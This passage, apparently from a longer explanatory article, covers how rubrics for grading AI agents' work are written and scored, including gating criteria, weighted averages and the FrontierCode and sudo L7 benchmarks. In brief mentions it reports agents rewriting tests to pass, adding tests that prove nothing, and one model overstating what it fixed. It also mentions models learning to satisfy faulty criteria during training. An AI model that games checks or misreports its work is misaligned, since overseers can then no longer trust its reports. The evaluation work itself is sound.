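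Other methods use comparisons too. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria from pairs of answers while a model is in training. At that stage, the model can learn to satisfy a faulty criterion. Many of the new criteria concerned evidence and practical feasibility. *RubricArmor* (2026) adds a reviewing model to guard against bad repairs. The reviewer approves a change only if the change catches a confirmed fault, and it rejects new restrictions that the task doesn't support.

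### Criteria drift

People also change their criteria when they see real attempts, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, for up to 40 minutes each, to check whether GPT-3.5 had correctly picked out well-known people and things from tweets.

Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained hashtags like "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to reconsider what the ban on hashtags was for. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Someone who started by grading outputs found rules that were not in the prompt.

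The study was small, and the participants had little time. They might have settled on stable criteria after a few more hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the changes in criteria depended on the particular outputs that participants saw, and a new model will produce different outputs.

Criteria may drift because the grader is learning what the task requires, or because the grader is lowering the standard to fit whatever the model produces. Changing "all" to "most" could be either. To check, the grader can ask whether the person who needs the deliverable would have accepted the change before seeing any outputs. If so, the grader should also regrade the earlier work, since otherwise two identical outputs could get different verdicts. One participant kept giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

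It therefore makes sense to grade a trial batch and revise the criteria before finalizing them for the real comparison. One participant thought everybody should look at 20 outputs first. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of revision, which uses a "rubric-of-rubrics" to give people feedback on their criteria. In an experiment with 36 people, it helped them write better rubrics than simpler tools did, although the main judge of quality was a language model.

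### A rubric for one decision

Suppose that a company that makes insulin pumps is considering whether to enter a new country. The board will read a report and then commit money now, wait or stay out. The company can fund the project for 24 months before it needs income from sales there. The rubric for the report might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Gating? | What the board needs to know |
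|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation follows from the analysis | 5 | Yes | Whether to act on the advice |
| Approval time and cost are correct and sourced | 5 | Yes | Whether the company can afford to wait for its first sale |
| The financial model reconciles | 3 | No | How much money to commit |
| The report compares a serious alternative | 2 | No | Whether another plan would be better |
| The report names the uncertainties that would reverse the advice | 2 | No | When to stop or change course |

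A deliverable that does not meet a *gating criterion* fails, however good the rest of it is. Each criterion's weight sets how much it counts towards the score.

The two gating criteria cover errors that could lead the board to the wrong decision. The company can't sell pumps until the regulator approves them. If approval takes 30 months instead of the 12 stated in the report, the money will run out before the first sale. The figure needs a source so that the company's regulatory staff can check it before the board commits anything. The recommendation matters just as much, because some board members will read little else. If the analysis predicts a loss in every scenario and the summary still recommends entering the market, polishing the report will make the bad advice more convincing.

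The financial model reconciles if its sums are right and the text, tables and spreadsheet give the same figures. A mismatch can often be fixed in an hour, so this criterion isn't gating. A report with an error large enough to change its recommendation would also fail the first criterion, since the corrected analysis would no longer support that recommendation.

The board is choosing between options, so it needs at least one alternative that the company could carry out, such as selling through a local distributor, with costs worked out in the same way. It also needs to know what could make the advice wrong. If the advice depends entirely on whether the public health insurer will pay for the pumps, the board may prefer to wait for that decision before it spends much.

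A company that could easily fund a 30-month wait might not make approval time gating.

Four of these five criteria would suit almost any strategic report. The other, about approval, is specific to regulated products but doesn't name a country. A grader without regulatory training couldn't apply it until an expert added the name of the authority, the current fees and the usual approval time for this type of pump. The expert would also have to update these details for each new country and whenever the rules changed.

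The company should also try the rubric on a few draft reports. Two drafts might pass all five criteria even though one assumes the insurer will pay from the first day and the other assumes patients will pay for themselves. The rubric would then be incomplete, and the fifth criterion should mention insurance explicitly. A criterion requiring the report to recommend opening a local office would be unfair, because a report that recommends using a distributor or staying out could be just as good.

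## How does a rubric turn many judgments into one score?

The insulin-pump rubric produces five verdicts on each report, but the board has to either accept the report or send it back. Somebody has to choose how to combine the five verdicts into one result.

Teachers distinguish between *holistic* and *analytic* scoring. In holistic scoring, the grader considers all the qualities together and gives one overall grade. In analytic scoring, the grader judges each criterion separately, and a rule combines the verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for analytic grading, uses a separate call to the model grader for each criterion to try to reduce the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. For example, a grader impressed by a report's charts might give its arithmetic a higher mark than it deserves.

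A holistic grader can take account of a fault that no criterion mentions. But a grade of 3 out of 5 doesn't show what to fix, and it may also be less stable than a score built from separate components. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks such as planning a trip. They had a model regrade 50 finished attempts five times each. A single overall grade typically varied by 4.5 points out of 100. Scores built from separate components varied by 2.6 points, or by 1.4 when the grader also had the results of automated checks and of checks against the cited web pages. The holistic grader could only give whole numbers from 1 to 5, so any change in its grade moved the score by 20 points or more, which probably explains part of the difference.

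Splitting the grade into components exposed few additional errors. The holistic grader caught 80.7% of the 472 errors the researchers planted in the work, and the component grader caught 83.1%. The additional checks raised the figure to 90.7%, but that version also raised false alarms on 11.7% of unaltered claims.

### Weighted averages and penalties

The usual analytic rule is a weighted average. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and its verdict *vᵢ* is 1 when the work meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

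*S* = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research reports for everyday life and work, scores each task this way and then averages the scores across tasks, so a task with 30 criteria counts the same as a task with ten.

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of 1,100 questions in finance and law, weights range from −10 to 10. When the weight is negative, a verdict of 1 means the fault is present, and the answer loses points. The denominator includes only the positive weights, because a perfect answer earns all of those and has none of the faults. Suppose the insulin-pump rubric, whose weights add up to 17, had a sixth criterion, "the report cites a source that does not exist", with weight −4. A report that met the other five criteria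 but cited a nonexistent source would score (17 − 4)/17 = 0.76.

Rewording the criterion changes the score. If it is worded as "every cited source exists" with weight +4, the same report gets 17/21 = 0.81. An empty file goes from 0 to 4/21 = 0.19, since it contains no false citations. *PRBench* also includes a formula that gives the same score for either wording, by adding the size of the negative weights to both the numerator and the denominator. Here it gives 0.81 for the report and 0.19 for the empty file.

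If a rubric averages its criteria, a blank answer can earn substantial credit. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) has 791 criteria for 70 questions about professional spreadsheets. About a third of the criteria forbid a particular error or apply only if the answer includes a certain item, and a blank answer meets nearly all of these. Instead of averaging, Garre and colleagues pass only answers that meet every criterion, and each of their rubrics has at least one criterion that a blank answer fails, so a blank answer cannot pass.

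Penalties can also push a score below zero. Many benchmarks *clip* negative scores, or replace them with zero, but at different stages. *PRBench* averages over all tasks and clips only the average, whereas *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of production workflows, clips each task's score. If an agent scores 0.6 on one task and −0.4 on another, *PRBench*'s method gives 0.1 and *SQBench*'s gives 0.3. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests knowledge of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores on the grounds that a wrong answer with fabrications is actively misleading. That seems right for the pump company too, since a misleading report could do more damage than no report.

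### Trees of criteria

A long rubric is easier to manage as a tree. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. They ran each agent's program on a fresh machine and graded what it produced. They had written the rubric for each paper with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper.

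The top of each tree is a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. This requirement branches into individual contributions, then experiments, and finally *leaves*, which are criteria small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Together, the trees have 8,316 leaves. The grader marks each leaf as pass or fail, each parent gets the weighted average of its children, and the average at the top is the score. If a branch has a quarter of the total weight and a leaf has half the weight within that branch, the leaf counts for an eighth of the score.

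Multiplying out these shares gives an ordinary weighted list, so a tree's score is still a weighted average. The tree's advantage is that splitting a criterion doesn't make its topic count for more. If someone replaces "the financial model reconciles", with weight 3, with three narrower criteria of weight 3 each, the topic's share of a flat list rises from 3/17 to 9/23 (18% to 39%), although nobody decided it had become more important. In a tree, the three new criteria divide the original share.

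*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to financial spreadsheets. It sorts 129 criteria into 12 categories, each with a fixed share of the score. The 36 formatting criteria together count for only 9.5% of the score, while the three accuracy criteria count for 19%.

Starace and colleagues also deliberately count some achievements more than once. For a single result, one leaf may check whether the code exists, another whether it ran, and a third whether the result matches the paper. A match alone would show success, but matches are hard to achieve, so the other leaves give credit for progress. The best model they tested in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. Some of that credit may be for code that never produced the results, so the score doesn't mean the model reproduced a fifth of them. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were pursuing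 doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, and the model o1 scored 26.6%.

### Two reports that change places

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Gating criteria prevent this. Here are two attempts at the market-entry report:

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation follows from the analysis (gating) | 5 | Not met | Met |
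| Approval time and cost are correct and sourced (gating) | 5 | Met | Met |
| The financial model reconciles | 3 | Met | Not met |
| The report compares a serious alternative | 2 | Met | Not met |
| The report names the uncertainties that would reverse the advice | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Weighted score | | 12/17 = 0.71 | 10/17 = 0.59 |
| Result with gates | | Fail | Pass |

Attempt A is thorough, but its recommendation contradicts its analysis. Attempt B's recommendation follows from its analysis, and its approval figures are correct. However, some numbers in its text differ slightly from the spreadsheet, and it doesn't cover alternatives or uncertainties.

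A scores higher when the verdicts are averaged, but with gates A fails and B passes. The individual verdicts are the same under both rules, but only averaging lets thoroughness make up for advice that contradicts the evidence. The choice of scoring rule is therefore a judgment about quality, and someone who knows what the board needs should make it.

The board might reasonably reject both reports by keeping the gates and also requiring a score of at least 0.7. Huang and colleagues similarly pass a task if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5.

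A large enough weight can have the same effect as a gate. If both gating criteria had weight 8 instead of 5, A would score 15/23 = 0.65 and B would score 16/23 = 0.70. Any weight above 7 puts B ahead, because the other three criteria have a combined weight of 7. Labeling a criterion as gating is clearer than leaving that decision implicit in the weights.

Similar reversals happen in practice. Among 19 agents in *EverydayBench*, one that ran GPT-6 Sol in the program Qwen Code came seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate, while one that ran GPT-6 Luna in Codex came eighth by mean score and tenth by pass rate. An agent that does some tasks very well and fails others completely would rank higher by pass rate than by mean score, as the first agent did. The reversal between these two agents is small, though, since their pass rates differed by only two tasks out of 77, and the two rankings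 were similar across all 19 agents.

Some evaluations report both a pass-or-fail decision and a score. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) uses the worst criterion to decide whether work passes and an average for the score. *sudo L7* (2026) uses its most severe criteria as a pass-or-fail gate and also calculates a weighted score.

### When every criterion is a gate

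Under the strictest rule, work passes only if it meets every criterion. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, because its rubrics list only what a professional would consider essential. In January 2026, the best agent met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task but passed only 24.0% of attempts.

A rule that requires every criterion to be met becomes much harder to pass as the rubric grows. Suppose a rubric has 22 criteria, an agent meets each one 95% of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance of meeting all 22 is 0.95²², or about 32%. Allowing one miss raises it to about 70%. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long policy documents, reports both a strict pass rate and a more lenient one.

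Failures usually aren't independent. Suppose an agent is careless in one attempt out of ten, meeting each criterion only half the time, and meets every criterion in the other nine. It still meets each criterion 95% of the time overall, but about 90% of its attempts now pass. At that same 95% rate, the share of attempts that pass could be as high as 95%, if all the failures fell in the same attempts. It could also be zero, because 22 criteria at 95% leave an average of 1.1 misses per attempt, enough for every attempt to have at least one.

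In *APEX-Agents*, failures seem to cluster in the same tasks. If the best agent had met each criterion independently 39.5% of the time, it would have passed about 2% of tasks with four criteria, which is roughly the average number. Its actual pass rate was 24%. Some tasks have only one criterion, which explains part of the gap, and some tasks are harder than others.

One mistake can also cause several failures. A wrong approval time in the pump report, for example, can fail both gating criteria. The report then loses 10 of the 17 points under the weighted average, while under the strict rule the second failure does not lower the score further.

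Grader errors are another problem for long lists of criteria. The grader in *MBABench-2.0* judges up to 109 criteria per spreadsheet and wrongly finds a violation in about 1.8% of the criteria that the work meets. If those errors are independent, a perfect spreadsheet would pass all 109 only 14% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore require correct final calculations but tolerate a few violations at each of four levels of importance. A perfect spreadsheet should then pass about 95% of the time. Even under this rule, the best agent passes only 16% of tasks.

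When a rubric is a short list of necessary steps, requiring every criterion to be met may give results close to an overall judgment. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks with an average of 8.4 criteria each, the share of attempts that met every criterion was within about 2.3 percentage points of the share that a holistic grader passed. However, the two methods may not have passed the same attempts.

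### Objections to the single score

One complaint is that weights look more exact than they are. Poeltl and colleagues assign their criteria base weights of 12, 5, 2 or 1, which they say finance experts "set by judgment". Their formula then turns these into shares of the score, such as 2.94%, that are more precise than the judgments behind them.

In practice, a grader can try other weights and see whether the conclusion changes. Attempt A has a higher average than B as long as the recommendation's weight is below 7, so A stays ahead whether that weight is 4 or 6. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) ran a broader test, changing the weights and the grouping while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. None of the changes gave a consistent improvement. However, it compared only averaging rules, so the result provides little evidence about gates.

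A pass rate depends heavily on the chosen cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 54.55% of tasks in *EverydayBench* at the chosen cutoff of 85%, but it would pass 85.71% at a cutoff of 75% and only 11.69% at 95%. The ranking of agents barely changes between cutoffs of 75% and 90%, so it is more trustworthy than any single pass rate.

Equal weights have the same problem because they are also a choice. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that they give a doubtful verdict as much influence as a certain one. Equal weights may also have unequal effects. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), graders that give continuous scores can separate good from bad work more widely on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much. With verdicts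 of 0 or 1, the two would count equally.

Another complaint is that counting the same thing twice inflates a dimension. Trees and fixed category shares prevent this when the duplicates are in the same branch, but not when they are in different ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes RRD, a method that gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree, regardless of how important they are. But two criteria can both matter even if their verdicts usually agree. A rubric's author can instead ask whether a report could sensibly meet one criterion and miss the other, and remove one of them if it couldn't.

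The most serious complaint is that an average can hide a fatal flaw, as it does for Attempt A. In *MBABench-2.0*, an unchanged input file would generally score around 50%, because so many criteria concern structure and format. Gates are the obvious remedy, but one wrong verdict on a gate can fail a good report, so it makes sense to use few of them and have a person check any failure.

When a rubric has few components, a high overall cutoff can reject many of the same attempts as a minimum component score. Huang and colleagues found that removing their minimum would have let through only 5 more of 1,463 attempts. Their tasks have about four components each. If four components count equally, an attempt that scores 2 on one needs a perfect 5 on the other three to reach 85%. Under a 176-point rubric like the investment tool's, an attempt could lose 26 points and still reach 85%, which leaves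 room for a serious error.

All these checks take little work if the evaluator stores every verdict along with the evidence for it. Anyone can then re-score the work under different weights, cutoffs or gates without grading it again, as Huang and colleagues did. Hiding the weights from the grader also helps. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) does this in a tree modelled on *PaperBench*, and measures the accuracy of the verdicts separately from the weights.

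Stored verdicts also make it easy to search for a scoring rule that favours a preferred model. *SQBench* guards against this by fixing its main rule in advance and reporting the alternatives separately.

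## How can a whole piece of software be graded?

Someone writing a rubric for a whole application can easily forget an entire kind of quality, such as whether the program recovers after a crash, and the scoring rule can't make up for a missing criterion. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 is a useful checklist for finding such gaps. Its current edition, from 2023, divides software product quality into nine characteristics and 40 narrower ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) adopts the 2023 text unchanged.

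### Nine kinds of quality

For the password manager, the nine characteristics might divide like this between programs and people:

| Characteristic | A program can check | Judgment has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Whether a saved login is still there after a restart | Whether the functions cover what the user needs, including needs that nobody wrote down |
| Performance efficiency | Seconds to unlock, memory used with 5,000 logins | How slow is too slow |
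| Compatibility | Whether it can import a file from a rival product | Which other products matter |
| Interaction capability | Whether every button works from the keyboard | Whether an elderly parent could learn to use it |
| Reliability | Whether the data survive a crash in the middle of a save | Which failures are likely enough to test |
| Security | Whether the stored file contains any readable password | Whether the design would stop an attack that nobody has tried yet |
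| Maintainability | Duplicated code, share of the code that tests run | Whether another programmer could understand and change it |
| Flexibility | Whether it installs on each listed system | Which future changes are worth preparing for |
| Safety | Whether a warning appears when a test triggers a fault | Which dangers to people or property exist |

The standard doesn't rank the nine characteristics, because priorities depend on who uses the system and for what. Safety hardly matters for a password manager, but unsafe software in an insulin pump would surely fail, whatever its other scores.

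A companion standard suggests how to measure each characteristic. In the draft of its new edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), most measures are fractions between 0 and 1. Functional completeness, for example, is 1 − *A*/*B*, where *A* is the number of specified functions missing from the product and *B* is the total number specified. A password manager with 18 of its 20 specified functions scores 0.9.

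Some of these measures need human judgment before a program can count anything. The undo measure divides the number of tasks that offer an undo or ask for confirmation by the number of tasks where users could benefit from either. A program can find the undo buttons, but a person has to decide that deleting a login needs one and that changing the color scheme doesn't. For measures of interaction, the draft recommends tests by representative users and says the results will be somewhat subjective. It gives no pass mark for any measure, since an acceptable response time depends on the product and its users. The completeness measure counts only the functions in the specification, so an application can score 1.0 and still lack something essential.

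ISO/IEC 25010 distinguishes three ways to collect evidence: inspecting the code and documents, running the product, and observing people as they use it. In its example of a menu, an inspector can check whether the menu follows design guidelines, a test can show whether users manage to operate it, and observation can show whether it helps them finish their work. Good inspection results make good results in use more likely but don't guarantee them.

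### FrontierCode: maintainers write the criteria

METR paid maintainers to review finished patches one at a time. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards so that programs and model graders could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers took part, and each task took over 40 hours of their time. The agent gets a short description of the work and the project's guidelines on tests and style, and has to infer everything else from the code, as a human contributor would.

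The benchmark uses six kinds of check:

| Check | How it works | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Runs the maintainer's tests on the patched code | Correct behavior |
| Command | Runs a command, such as the project's build, which must finish without an error | Build, style and damage to existing functions |
| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail | Whether those tests detect the problem |
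| Adaptive | A language model adjusts the reference tests or the application code so that they fit together, then the tests run | Correct behavior when many solutions are valid |
| Scope | Limits which files the patch may touch and how much it may change, sometimes with a model's help | Unnecessary edits |
| Prompt | A language model compares the patch with a criterion written in plain language | Readability and conventions |

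The adaptive tests address faults like the one in the pylint task, whose tests required the name `get_annotation`. A language model can change the name in the test before running it. But the model might also change what the test checks, and so pass a wrong solution.

The reverse check catches tests that prove nothing. It would have rejected most of the tests that came with the AI-written speed improvements described earlier, because those tests also passed on the old, slow code. But the check is only a minimum, because if a patch adds a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, however little the test checks.

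Lu and colleagues call some of the criteria *blockers*, which they reserve for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

Blockers can be strict. In one task, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 did so, but when a warning ran over several lines, it used the new function only for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails because if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will go there. The pasted totals in the spreadsheet example had the same kind of fault. Even so, another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a small follow-up.

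The maintainers also tested their criteria before using them. The person who wrote each task tried to pass it with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, and wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether it failed. They also had to write four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores spread out. Devin searched for further loopholes, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

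Lu and colleagues first claim that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, meaning that fewer wrong solutions pass. Later they use the same figure to claim 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, which would also include good solutions that fail. They base the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts but don't explain how they decided which solutions were correct. Fewer errors are plausible after so much work on the criteria, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

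Outsiders can't easily check FrontierCode, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's own leaderboard and gives that revision a rating of "Not enough info", which doesn't mean that Epoch AI found a fault. Still, Cognition has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents, and Devin is one of the programs in which it runs the models.

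Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The new criteria put more weight on *thoroughness*, which means meeting requirements that the agent should work out from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a similar place, a thorough agent fixes both.

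In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Reviewers often found cases that the merged code didn't handle, and in one project an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Maintainers' decisions are therefore an imperfect standard too, though they are the best one available for a patch.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.0 with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The eight models Cognition compares were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but span 28 points on version 2.0. These are average scores, not pass rates. A patch that clears every blocker can earn at most full marks, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared them all in at least 45.5% of its attempts. Cognition reports each model at its best-performing reasoning setting, which slightly inflates all the scores.

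### sudo L7: grading the work and the report on it

FrontierCode's criteria cover only the patch. The benchmark *sudo L7*, by the data company Surge AI, also covers how the agent worked and what it told the user. "L7" stands for the rank of staff engineer, a senior programmer who has to notice what a request leaves out.

Each of the 60 tasks is based on a point where a leading model had failed. An engineer at staff level or above turned it into a request a colleague might send, such as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?" Ten of the requests contain a false premise. The code comes from 25 projects, and 38 of the tasks use private production code from three companies, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

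The engineer also wrote a rubric, which the agent never sees. The 60 rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. Surge AI keeps these criteria secret, but its researchers published an invented example in the same format. In the example, a user's partners send automatic notifications to an application and keep resending any that it fails to process, so the user asks for the application to reply "received" every time. Following the request literally would stop the resending but permanently lose the failed notifications. To meet the criterion, the agent must either preserve those notifications or warn the user about the loss. A note to the grader lists several acceptable designs and includes an instruction to judge the outcome instead of the method, so that an unusual but valid solution doesn't fail.

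Every criterion belongs to at least one of eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Criteria | Gating criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Whether the requested change works | 391 | 171 |
| Engineering craft | Design, security and fit with the existing system | 271 | 53 |
| Verification | Whether the agent checked its work, including unusual cases | 255 | 58 |
| Thought partnership | Questioning wrong assumptions and raising unstated risks | 182 | 51 |
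| Communication | Explaining decisions and remaining limits | 160 | 35 |
| Practical judgment | Reusing what exists and avoiding needless complexity | 106 | 14 |
| Persistence | Following through and recovering from setbacks | 104 | 22 |
| Truthful reporting | Whether the agent's account of its work is accurate | 90 | 66 |

Most criteria also have one of four severities. The 69 *crux* criteria state the point of the task. Missing one of the 305 *critical* criteria ruins the work, and missing one of the 632 *major* criteria might ruin it. Another 191 criteria are *minor*. The remaining 90 are extra credit and have no severity. Only the 374 crux and critical criteria are gating.

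The agent has up to five hours and no access to the web. Nobody answers its questions while it works, so it can only ask for clarification in its final report. When it has finished, a program runs automated checks in 44 of the 60 tasks, usually the project's own tests. The grader receives the results as evidence, but they don't count towards the score directly. The grader also sees the agent's changes, so it can tell if the agent has rewritten a test to make it pass. The grader can also conclude that a test is too narrow for the task.

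GPT-6 Sol serves as an *agentic grader*, a model that can open files, run code and use the product before it gives its verdicts. It reads the *transcript*, the record of the agent's messages, commands and tool results. It also inspects and runs the code, and for 17 tasks it can use a browser to try the application. Notes from the task's author supply facts about the project, with references to specific files. The grader marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence. It doesn't see the severity ratings, so they can't affect its verdicts.

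An attempt passes only if it gets a full pass, not a partial, on every gating criterion. Missing a major or minor criterion doesn't fail the attempt. Each of 19 models made three attempts at every task. Three Claude models led the 13 November 2026 leaderboard. Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and the older Claude Fable 5.1 each passed between 31% and 34%, and none of the other 13 models passed more than 18.9%.

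With only 60 tasks, chance has a large effect on these figures. Three attempts at each task make 180 attempts per model, but they carry less information than attempts at 180 different tasks, because an agent that misreads a request once will often misread it again. The researchers therefore calculate two margins of error for a pass rate *p*. If a model's attempts are as good as 180 independent ones, the 95% margin is

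1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/180)

If the three attempts at a task always end the same way, there are in effect only 60 attempts, so 60 replaces 180 in the formula. For a model that passes half the time, the margin is then 12.7 points, compared with 7.3 if all 180 attempts are independent. The true margin should lie between the two.

At most 6.1 points separate the top three models, so their order means little. The 20-point improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is more than chance would explain even in the worse case, as are 78 of the 171 gaps between pairs of models. These margins don't account for mistakes by the grader, although in a small study three other candidate graders agreed with engineers about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. The pass rates also don't describe performance on ordinary work, because Surge AI chose tasks that a leading model had failed. A random sample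 of requests would probably be easier.

Of the 374 gating criteria, 203 (54%) have nothing to do with functional correctness. In 55 of the 60 tasks, an attempt whose code works can still fail over something like an unchecked assumption or a false claim in the report. Truthful reporting has the fewest criteria of any dimension, but nearly three quarters of them are gating. In one task, Opus 5.5 failed after claiming to have fixed a problem it had only partly fixed. The 54% is a share of criteria, so it doesn't show how many attempts had working code but failed for another reason.

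### A feature that already existed

One of the tasks uses a charitable giving app that can already split a donation across several organizations. A user asks for a way to do this, as long as the parts add up to the amount pledged. Opus 5.5 built a new interface and new database structures for the request, although it came across the relevant existing code while it worked. All 267 of its tests passed, along with four more in a browser.

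More tests on the new code would not have revealed the mistake, because the code did what the user had asked. The app is now harder to maintain because it has two separate mechanisms for one feature, and whoever changes the rules for donations will have to remember both. According to *sudo L7*, a staff engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed. The user may never have found that feature, in which case a clearer menu might have been enough, or it may have lacked something, in which case Opus could have learned what was missing instead of guessing.

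A rubric writer who didn't know the app could not have written a criterion about the existing feature, and would probably have been impressed by the 267 tests. This is a good reason to have people who know the code write the rubric, as Surge AI and Cognition do.

Other tasks require more caution. In one, the user wants a spelling mistake corrected in a configuration file. The fix takes one line, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among the servers. The agent has to notice this and warn the user before deployment. A benchmark with only such tasks would reward an agent that warns about everything, so Surge AI also includes requests where the right response is to do very little.

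Six of the eight models that Cognition compares are also on the *sudo L7* leaderboard:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0, average score | sudo L7, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 31.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 16.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 12.2% |

The two columns are on different scales, but the rankings are similar. The clearest difference is that Astra nearly matches Opus on FrontierCode but is 15 points behind on *sudo L7*. One possible reason is that *sudo L7* also grades the agent's report to the user. The tasks and scoring rules also differ, so this comparison can't show whether that is the cause.

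### Applications built from a description

In both of these benchmarks, the agent works on existing code. When an agent builds a new application, a grader has to do more than read the code. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) points out that some code looks correct but has faults that only show up in a browser. Benchmarks of web applications therefore increasingly use agents that click and type as a user would.

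*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build complete, working web applications from 100 descriptions written in ordinary language. A browser agent then carries out set workflows, 964 in all, and the score depends on how many of the steps succeed. For a password manager, one workflow might be to create an account, save a login, sign out, sign back in and copy the password. Because the agent looks for the right button itself, an application doesn't fail merely for showing a plus sign instead of the words "Add login". But the agent can misread a page, and may then grade the application wrongly.

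If software has a detailed design, a program can grade it instead. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a full set of page designs and written requirements. People marked 8,487 interactive components in the designs for 18 applications, and a program looks for each one in the finished application and tests what it does. The best of 14 systems reached a joint score of 0.553 out of 1 for web applications and 0.378 for Android ones. On the web, 13 of the 14 did worse at making components work than at putting them in the right place. In 90.1% of the web applications that Guo and colleagues audited, the program found controls that didn't respond, which a grader with only screenshots would probably have missed. This method needs a design that specifies what every page should contain, so it doesn't suit software built from a short request, such as two sentences asking for a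 password manager.

In *WebGameBench* (2026), coding agents build browser games from fixed specifications, and a grader plays each game in a real browser and labels it excellent, usable or unusable. Across 111 tasks, the best configuration had a usable rate of 76.9% and an excellent rate of only 20.2%. People independently reviewed some of the games, and their verdicts on whether a game was usable broadly agreed with the grader's. This supports the usable rate more than the excellent rate, because people can agree that a game is playable and still disagree about whether it is excellent.

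No single kind of grader can cover the whole ISO list. For example, an agent that only used the browser couldn't tell that a password manager stores its passwords unencrypted on a server. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) combines several kinds of grader for its web tasks. Programs run tests and check files and formats, models judge text and screenshots, and an agent operates the running product to see whether workflows succeed and data persist.

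*JoyFrontBench* (2026) based its criteria for new applications on interviews with more than 30 engineers and data analysts at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, about the web pages and applications they needed. The researchers turned the answers into 100 specifications with 2,596 criteria, which three developers reviewed. A strong coding model then built each application, and the researchers tried it by hand before they finalized the criteria. To keep the tasks self-contained, they removed everything that depended on a database or a server, so the models being tested build only the part that users see, with invented data. For a password manager, this would leave out much of what matters.

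Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by asking for a copy of a program that already exists. The original then serves as the oracle, since anyone can run both programs and compare what they do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026. But customers who commission software usually want something that doesn't exist yet, so there is no original to compare it with.

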